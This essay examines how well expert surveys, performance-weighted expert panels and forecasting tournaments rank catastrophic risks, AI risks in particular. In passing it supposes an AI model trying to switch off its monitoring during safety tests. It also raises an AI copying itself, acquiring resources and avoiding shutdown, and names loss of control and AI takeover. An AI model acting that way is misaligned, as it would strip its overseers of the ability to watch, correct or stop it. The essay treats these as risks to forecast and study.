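The World Economic Forum surveys experts and leaders about global risks every year. Its *Global Risks Report 2020* appeared in mid-January 2020, about two months before the World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic. Respondents had rated 30 risks for likelihood over the next ten years and for impact. Infectious diseases came tenth for impact and were not in the top ten for likelihood.

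The low likelihood rating is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems. If a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 has a 2% chance of starting each year, it has about an 18% chance of starting within ten years, and respondents would still be right to rate it less likely than extreme weather. Tenth place for impact is harder to defend, since it put infectious diseases below water crises and a breakdown of information infrastructure. That ranking could still be right, because nobody has seen the worst version of those other risks.

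Changes in the rankings over time are more informative. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the 2015 report ranked infectious diseases second for impact. They ranked tenth in 2020 and first in 2021. The survey's respondents and some of its categories changed over these years, but the damage a pandemic could do can't have changed nearly as much as the rankings did. The ratings seem to have followed recent news, which is a bad sign for any list used to prepare for rare events.

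The same series also has successes. The 2007 report ranked a collapse in asset prices first for impact and an oil price shock fifth. Oil reached a record price in July 2008, and the global financial crisis became acute that autumn. The 2020 report ranked extreme weather first for likelihood, which was correct but easy to predict because extreme weather happens every year. Measuring the overall record would require deciding what counts as each risk happening, applying that rule to every risk in every edition, and comparing the result with a simple baseline, such as repeating the previous year's list.

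The UK government came closer to predicting a pandemic but had the wrong disease in mind. In its 2017 National Risk Register, it ranked pandemic influenza among the most serious risks and estimated that it could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the country. It expected up to 100 deaths from other emerging infectious diseases. Covid-19, which belonged to this second category, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. That is within the range for influenza but more than 2,000 times the figure for other emerging diseases.

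The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied too heavily on one influenza scenario and had planned more for coping with a disease's effects than for preventing its spread. They had also paid too little attention to how one risk can set off others. The inquiry recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios instead of depending on a single reasonable worst case.

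Whether this was a hit or a miss depends on how broad the category is. A register with one entry for pandemics would have looked accurate. This one had separate entries for influenza and new diseases, and its estimate for new diseases was badly wrong. That mattered in practice because a stockpile of influenza drugs was no use against a coronavirus. A list of AI risks with an entry as broad as "misuse" will nearly always cover the next disaster, but it won't help anyone decide which safeguards to build.

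### A horizon scan ten years later

In a horizon scan, experts pick out emerging issues that few people have noticed. These scans are a fairer sample than Covid-19 because researchers can follow up every issue on a list, including those that came to nothing.

In *Ten Years On*, William Sutherland and colleagues (2019) reviewed what had become of 15 emerging issues for nature conservation identified in a 2009 scan. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had minor effects, and three had not emerged. So 11 of the 15 (73%) had at least moderate effects.

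That is a respectable result for a group that was looking for obscure topics. But Sutherland also led the original scan, and "moderate" is vague enough to allow generous scoring. Independent reviewers who did not know which issues had been on the list would give a more reliable score.

The 73% also has no baseline. The participants chose the 15 issues from a longer set of candidates, and their selection would have added almost nothing if 70% of the rejected candidates had also turned out to matter, but would have shown real skill if only 20% had. The figure also doesn't measure how many important issues the scan missed altogether. Committees that rank AI risks could make both checks possible by publishing every candidate they considered, with its score and the date, and stating in advance what would count as each risk coming true.

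## Does weighting experts by their past accuracy give better estimates?

The AI rankings described so far gave every expert's rating or vote the same weight, regardless of the expert's past accuracy. Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who do better on seed questions, whose answers the analyst can check but the experts don't know. Its best-known form is the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke at Delft University of Technology. Panels have since used it to assess risks from volcanoes, nuclear accidents and food poisoning. It usually produces narrower ranges than equal weighting, but they are slightly less well calibrated. The gain in the accuracy of the central estimate looks smaller, and there is little evidence on whether the method would help with rare catastrophes.

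### Scoring an expert

Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for each seed question and each question of interest. For example, an expert asked how many cases an AI incident database will add next year might answer 200, 400 and 900. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true number is below 200, a 45% chance that it is between 200 and 400, a 45% chance that it is between 400 and 900, and a 5% chance that it is above 900.

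The calibration score tests whether the true answers to the seed questions fall into the four intervals at those rates. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, start from this statistic:

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

N is the number of seed questions, s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers in each interval, and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). The calibration score is the p-value of T, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 seed questions, five experts might score as follows:

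| True answers in the four intervals | Answers outside the 90% range | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 6, 4, 4, 6 | 12 | 30.0 | 0.0000014 |

For the last expert, T = 2 × (12 × ln 6 + 8 × ln(4/9)), or about 30. An expert with eight answers outside the range gets about a hundredth of the score of an expert with four. Differences between high scores mean little, because a perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1.

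An expert could do well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so a second score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, then usually extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is

I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

where r₁ to r₄ are the widths of the expert's four intervals as shares of the whole range. The analyst averages this score over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, percentiles of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, while percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Experts can raise this score simply by sounding more confident, so it is useful only in combination with calibration.

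An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that calibration reaches a cut-off α:

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the first expert in the table always gives the wide percentiles and the last always gives the narrow ones. Their products are 0.23 and 0.0000016, so the last expert gets less than a thousandth of 1% of the weight even without a cut-off. In practice, the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. This often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all of it.

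The combined estimate is a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions, which can differ greatly from an average of their percentiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert with a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another with a range of 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, while averaging their distributions keeps most of the probability in the two original ranges.

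### What the weights reward

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether Cooke's weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. The weights encourage honesty only across a whole set of answers. Over many questions, experts can expect the most weight if the percentiles they report match their beliefs.

In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke defended scoring sets of forecasts as a whole with an example of two forecasters who predict rain on 1,000 days. Both give each of the probabilities 5%, 15%, 25%, and so on up to 95% on 100 days. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5 of the 100 days given 5%, 15 of the 100 days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on the rest. Only the first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score (0.08 against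 0.17).

Cooke uses this example to argue against weighting experts by such scores. But anyone who needs a ranking would prefer the second forecaster, who gave every wet day a higher probability than every dry day. The classical model mainly rewards calibration, which doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Organisers who want a ranking could therefore also check how well each expert orders the seed questions.

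### Tests on questions that did not set the weights

In 27 of the 45 panels, performance weighting scored higher than both equal weighting and the best single expert. This is a weak test, because Cooke and Goossens used the same seed questions to set the weights and compare the results. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also objects that they judged the results by the formula used to set the weights, the product of calibration and information.

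A fairer test is to wait for the answers to the questions of interest, but panels usually estimate things that nobody can observe soon. One exception was a panel of three portfolio managers and two risk analysts. They estimated office rents in Dutch cities as seed questions and the rents of an investment firm's own properties as questions of interest. The firm's actual rents were available a year later. Over all 31 questions, including the 16 original seeds, the calibration score was 0.82 with performance weights and 0.005 with equal weights.

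Otherwise, researchers hold back some of the seed questions. Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested the result on the missing question. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng (2009) also left out one question at a time in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that Lin and Cheng found no significant difference between the two methods across 40 panels, after an earlier analysis of 28 panels had favoured performance weighting.

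Cooke replied that leaving out one question is biased against the method, and Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, which makes the combined forecast 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the other nine tosses give the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80%). Removing a result therefore shifts weight toward the expert who thought it less likely. This is a fair objection, although the example uses simpler weights than Cooke's, and the bias should shrink as the number of seed questions grows.

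Cooke divided the seed questions of 13 large panels into halves and used each half to predict the other. Cooke reports that performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons, but the two comparisons from each panel are not independent. Performance weighting won both comparisons in nine panels, one in two panels and neither in the other two. These results are encouraging, although some of the wins were very narrow.

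Larger tests give stronger evidence for performance weighting. Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, and performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 newer studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this strong would be about one in five million. Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and collaborators, but they have published the data, so critics can check it.

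### Narrower ranges or better central estimates

These wins came from higher information scores rather than better calibration. On held-back questions in the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, compared with an expected 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated expert. Colson and Cooke found that the information score was about twice as high with performance weights. According to Cooke and colleagues, doubling that score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the 90% range. This could help with ranking, since two risks are easier to put in order if their ranges overlap less.

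Performance weighting made little difference to the accuracy of the central estimate in one American panel. The panel's 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but combining their probability distributions gave a median close to 200, with either equal or performance weights.

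The pattern is similar across 570 predictions that Cooke and colleagues analysed. A plain average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.65 times as large as that of the median of a performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as that of the median of an equally weighted distribution. Switching from performance weights to equal weights therefore raised the typical error by about 13% (1.65 ÷ 1.46 = 1.13). This may overstate the benefit of performance weighting, because the researchers appear to have used the same questions to set the weights and measure the errors.

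Performance weighting probably improves central estimates a little, but the results vary more than those on the combined score. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million held-back predictions, but these predictions came from repeatedly splitting 62 studies, so they are far from independent. Cooke mentions earlier work that found no significant difference. In the property study, the equally weighted medians were slightly closer to the truth, even though equal weighting gave much worse calibration.

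The cut-off may partly explain why the gain isn't larger. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions, then scored their combined percentiles on 40 new questions. With the usual optimised cut-off, which gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, the results ranged from 6% better than equal weighting to 1% worse. With no cut-off, they were 16% to 19% better. Real experts may have different faults from simulated ones, but the result fits what some practitioners already do. Cooke acknowledges that the analyst Willy Aspinall sets the cut-off so low that every expert gets some weight, and that this has worked well, although it doesn't really fit the theory behind the scores.

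### Real skill and noisy weights

Weighting can help only if some experts are consistently better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers to each seed question among a panel's members, 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If differences between experts were pure luck, only two or three real panels should have a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. They estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

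Even if some experts are better than others, equal weighting may do as well as performance weighting, because a short test may fail to identify the better experts. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions (test questions with known answers), Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions were used. A ranking of AI risks with such unstable weights could change completely if the organisers replaced three seed questions.

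In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe questioned whether experts should be weighted by their past accuracy. Cooke replied in a paper with the same title (Cooke, 2015) that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence could settle how useful such weighting is.

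The held-back tests are better evidence than this suggests, because they compare both methods on the same experts and questions. But they can't show whether skill on seed questions carries over to the questions of interest, because both parts of each test use only seed questions. An experiment could test this by using questions of interest with answers due within a year, fixing the scoring rules in advance and having a separate team choose the seed questions. It could also test whether a panel does better when its members know they will be scored.

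### Finding seed questions for AI

Cooke and Goossens say the main requirement is that skill on the seed questions be relevant to the questions of interest. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because studies indicate that performance on them doesn't predict how well experts judge quantities in their own field. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the classical model to study foodborne disease, describes the ideal seed question as one that nobody can answer yet but whose answer will become known later. The answer can become known during the study, as in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*.

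A question in the experts' field can still be a poor test of their accuracy. For a study of future space debris, experts estimated how much debris had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. They didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers fluctuated. Cooke and Goossens consider these seed questions unsuccessful because the experts had no relevant knowledge.

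For AI, useful seed questions might look like these:

| Risk | Possible seed question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | How many newly disclosed software flaws will attackers exploit within a week next quarter? | Whether an attack could shut down a power grid |
| Biological weapons | In a finished but unpublished trial, what share of novices completed a laboratory task with a chatbot's help? | Whether anyone would try to make a weapon and succeed |
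| Loss of control | In how many of 1,000 safety tests will a company's next model try to switch off its monitoring? | Whether it could do so outside a test, and what would happen next |
| False information | How many of 500 questions about current events will a popular chatbot get wrong next month? | How much the errors change what people do |

Unpublished test results would be especially convenient because the analyst could score the experts immediately. AI companies have many such results and could share them with the organisers, as long as their own employees didn't answer questions about them.

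Many of these answers would depend on how fast AI improves. If progress is faster than most experts expected, many answers may land above their medians, and that one surprise can make a well-calibrated expert look bad. Calleo shows that correlated seed questions carry less information than their number implies. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least ρ, the set is equivalent to fewer than 3.7/ρ independent questions, however many the analyst adds. For a correlation of 0.25, that is fewer than 15. In three studies on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent ones by Calleo's main estimates. Organisers of an AI panel should therefore mix questions about technical progress with others that depend on different things, such as regulation or the behaviour of criminals.

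### From ordinary incidents to catastrophes

Some panels have used mild events to test judgment about extreme ones. In a Dutch study of flood defences, the seed questions compared predicted and measured water levels about two metres above the baseline, and the questions of interest made the same comparison at more than 3.5 metres. This is reasonable because the same physical processes largely determine both. With AI, whether a small incident becomes a catastrophe may depend on things that small incidents don't reveal, such as whether several safeguards can fail at once. Skill at predicting next month's chatbot errors may be very weak evidence of skill at judging the risk of an AI takeover.

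The three percentiles are also badly suited to rare events. If one expert gives a deadly catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, they could state the same three percentiles for the number of deaths, because the catastrophe lies beyond the 95th percentile for both. The analyst could also ask for the 99th percentile, but 20 seed questions would be too few to test it well. If the true value exceeds an expert's 99th percentile 3% of the time instead of 1%, there is still a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that it never does so in 20 questions.

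The closest precedents for AI risks may be panels on deliberate human violence. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists panels on terrorism, political violence and geopolitics. In the political violence panel, all 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001, and performance weighting gave one of them 98% of the weight. Calleo's correction for related questions raised the scores, but the panel as a whole was still poorly calibrated. If AI experts did as badly, performance weighting would mostly pick out the least inaccurate one, and readers would have good reason to distrust the ranking however the experts were weighted.

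No published ranking of AI risks appears to have used the classical model as of December 2026. One obstacle is the time required, since Cooke and Goossens estimate that most studies take one to three person-months. The method also requires close contact with each expert, and Cooke and colleagues advise against simply sending questionnaires to a large group. Applying it to all 272 experts in the Delphi study of AI risks would therefore be difficult, but the organisers could interview 15 or 20 of them.

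Testing the experts on seed questions would be worthwhile even if the organisers kept equal weights. Cooke and Goossens see "no scientific objection" to equal weighting as long as the combined estimate is acceptably calibrated, and organisers can check that only with seed questions. If a risk has no relevant seed questions, they advise analysts to aim for something more modest, such as describing the range of opinion among experts. For misuse and everyday failures, organisers could probably find enough seed questions to check the panel's estimates. For an AI takeover, they would have to report the range of opinion without knowing which experts to trust more.

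## Can forecasting tournaments and pooled forecasts rank AI risks better?

Forecasting tournaments offer another way to find out whose judgment to trust. Participants give probabilities that events will happen by a fixed date, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Pooling the forecasts usually improves accuracy on everyday questions. But a good forecasting record is only weak evidence of who is right about AI catastrophes. No published tournament appears to have ranked a long list of AI risks.

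### How the pooling rule can change the order

Organisers can pool forecasts by taking their mean or median. They can also work with odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). The geometric mean of n forecasters' odds is

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and converting it back gives a probability of O/(1 + O). Forecasts of 1%, 5% and 20% have odds of 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is 0.051, or a probability of 4.9%, while the mean of the three probabilities is 8.7%.

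Some organisers then extremize the result, pushing it away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.5, odds of 0.051 become 0.0115, and the probability falls from 4.9% to 1.1%.

The table compares this risk with one on which the forecasters nearly agree:

| Pooling rule | Risk A (1%, 5%, 20%) | Risk B (4%, 6%, 8%) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.7% | 6.0% | A |
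| Median | 5.0% | 6.0% | B |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.9% | 5.8% | B |
| The same, extremized | 1.1% | 1.5% | B |

Extremizing every forecast with the same exponent keeps the risks in the same order by probability, but it can change their order by expected loss. Suppose the pooled forecasts are a 5% chance of losing $10 billion and a 20% chance of losing $2 billion, which give expected losses of $500 million and $400 million. An exponent of 1.5 changes the probabilities to 1.2% and 11.1%, and the expected losses to about $119 million and $222 million, so the second risk now ranks higher.

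Organisers can also give more weight to people with better forecasting records. If the person who gave risk A a 1% chance gets half the weight and the others get a quarter each, the mean falls to 6.8% and the geometric mean of odds to 3.3%.

The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to any forecaster who gives a risk a probability near zero. If the forecaster who said 1% had said 0.001% instead, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%. This is a serious drawback for forecasts of catastrophes, because it is very hard to test whether 0.001% is a better forecast than 1%.

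The case for extremizing is that forecasters often have different evidence. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes three equally common situations in which an event has a 10%, 50% or 70% chance. One expert can't tell the first two situations apart and says 30% in both, then 70% in the last. Another says 10% in the first and can't tell the other two apart, so says 60% in both. Both experts are perfectly calibrated, but the averages of their two forecasts are 20%, 45% and 65%. Extremizing would improve the first and last averages but push the middle one further from the true 50%. This argument doesn't apply if all the forecasters have seen the same evidence.

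### What the Good Judgment Project found

The best-known evidence on pooling comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015, it competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament set up by a US intelligence research agency. The team called its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters, and most of them stayed near the top in later years, so luck can't explain most of their success.

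*Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used the project's data to pool more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 events. Its method, an extremized geometric mean of odds, was more accurate than several widely used rules. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared polls of forecasters with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, using forecasts of 261 events by more than 2,400 people. The market prices were more accurate than a simple mean of the polls. But polls of forecasters who worked in teams were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and people with good records, and recalibrated the result.

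The accuracy of a pooled forecast depends on the pooling method as well as the forecasters. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* now attributes a lead of about 30% over intelligence analysts to the project's best-performing pooling method, although many writers have credited it to superforecasters. Some of the lead may therefore come from better statistical methods.

Recent tests of AI forecasters also suggest that selecting people or programs by their record can improve forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best forecasting bots did about as well as ten professional human forecasters, scoring 0.26 points per question below them. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below.

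These results come from questions that were resolved within months, so researchers could check which weights and exponents worked. An exponent that works for elections may work poorly for a catastrophe that forecasters give a 1% chance, and too few catastrophe questions have been resolved for anyone to find a better one.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply these methods to catastrophes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear, biological and other threats. The tournament had four stages and 172 questions, and participants forecast alone before working in teams. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and gave prizes for persuasive reasoning.

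Forecasts for dates as late as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored best.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey done after the tournament.

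| Hazard | More than 10% of people die within five years | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

Nuclear weapons rank above AI for catastrophe but well below it for extinction. Natural and engineered pathogens also swap places. A list of "the most dangerous risks" therefore needs a stated threshold, even with the same forecasters and pooling rule. The Delphi panel gave much higher probabilities of AI catastrophe partly because its threshold was a million deaths, compared with about 800 million in the XPT.

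AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction at 3%, much higher than superforecasters did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a smaller gap, in percentage points, for nuclear war. The two groups' extinction estimates differed about eightfold, but both groups ranked AI above nuclear war, and by a similar ratio. A comment below the announcement gives nuclear experts' median for extinction as 0.55%, so experts put extinction from AI at about 5.5 times the nuclear risk, and superforecasters put it at about 5.1 times.

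Neither group was a random sample. According to comments on the announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worked on AI risk. People who already worried about AI may have been more willing to spend months discussing it.

### Why debate closed so little of the gap

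After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. People who strongly believed in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run AI forecasts would be.

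The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled hastily written notes, teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, and replies that took more than a week. One had wanted to set up calls to explore disagreements in more depth.

In the institute's next project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people with opposing views for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned group, made up of domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The groups looked for cruxes, or questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One was whether an independent evaluator would find that a leading AI system could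 copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) presents the study as a test of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Neither group moved substantially towards the other, and participants expected that resolving one of the best cruxes would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon such harm could come and what form it would take.

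Faster AI progress alone would not bring the XPT groups into agreement either. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their forecast of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Under that assumption, the experts' forecast was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

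### How the forecasts have fared since 2022

By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The institute's accuracy report, summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found no significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

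Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

These four results favour the experts, but they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because fast progress in language models lay behind all of them. The experts may also have been right partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also further off than superforecasters on how much carbon dioxide machines would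 capture from the air.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts, superforecasters and the public roughly every month. It aims to track what these groups believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which had 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

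A 60% forecast for 2040 isn't wrong just because the event came early, but shorter-range forecasts did badly too:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026? | 5%, from top forecasters in summer 2026 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion, from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
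| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026, in hours of human work | 3.4 from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters | 3.1 by 8 May 2026 |

The first forecast comes from Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and the second from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who is also on the LEAP panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panellists' forecasts, yet AI scored 94% by September. However, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by 2026.

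New evidence has changed people's forecasts more than debate did. The third forecast in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which also repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters who answered both times raised their average by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20. Superforecasters' median date for AGI is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The two groups no longer differ much on how fast AI will advance, at least on these questions, but the survey did not ask both groups again for the probability of extinction.

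Forecasters who underestimate AI progress can misjudge the order of risks as well as their size. If they expected faster progress, dangers that need very capable systems, such as loss of control, would move up relative to harms that existing chatbots cause. Organisers could test this by asking forecasters to estimate each risk under slow and fast progress and checking whether the order changes.

### AI and biological weapons

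The institute also studied one AI risk in detail. In 2025 it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

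Most of the panel expected AI to reach expert level on a virology test only after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. The panel's risk forecasts therefore assumed that this capability was still years away.

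In real laboratory work, however, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether chatbots helped novices with biology tasks and found no significant difference on its core set. The institute had asked forecasters to predict the results, and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters did better than biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak, and their views converged.

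Experts predicted AI benchmark results better than superforecasters did, but they were worse at predicting whether AI helps people in a laboratory. A ranking of AI risks needs both kinds of judgment, because a capability becomes a disaster only if someone can and does use it. Relying on either group alone would be hard to justify on this record.

### Why good records barely test tail estimates

If an event has a true chance p and someone forecasts f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is the same for everyone, so the penalty for a wrong forecast is (f − p)². If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% understates the risk tenfold, but the penalty is only 0.009² = 0.000081. The penalty for forecasting 40% when the true chance is 50% is 0.01, more than 120 times as large.

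Suppose one forecaster correctly gives every such event a 1% chance, and another gives 0.1%. The second scores better on the 99 questions in 100 where the event doesn't happen. The first would need about 2,000 independent questions to build an average lead of twice its standard error. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, reduces this to about 1,100. That is still far more catastrophe questions than any tournament could resolve.

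The XPT's forecasts show how little can be learned by 2030 about whether superforecasters or AI experts forecast AI risk more accurately. Superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance, and AI experts gave it 0.35%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, someone who now thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right should favour the superforecasters by only 50.1% to 49.9%.

The accuracy report found no significant relationship between XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, with all correlations close to zero. Weighting participants by their forecasting records would therefore do little to show which catastrophe estimates to believe.

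The AI experts with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The five in the top fifth gave a median 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. But people can score well on this measure by knowing what others think. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts together for years, so their advantage may not carry over to predicting AI.

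### Questions that could tell people more

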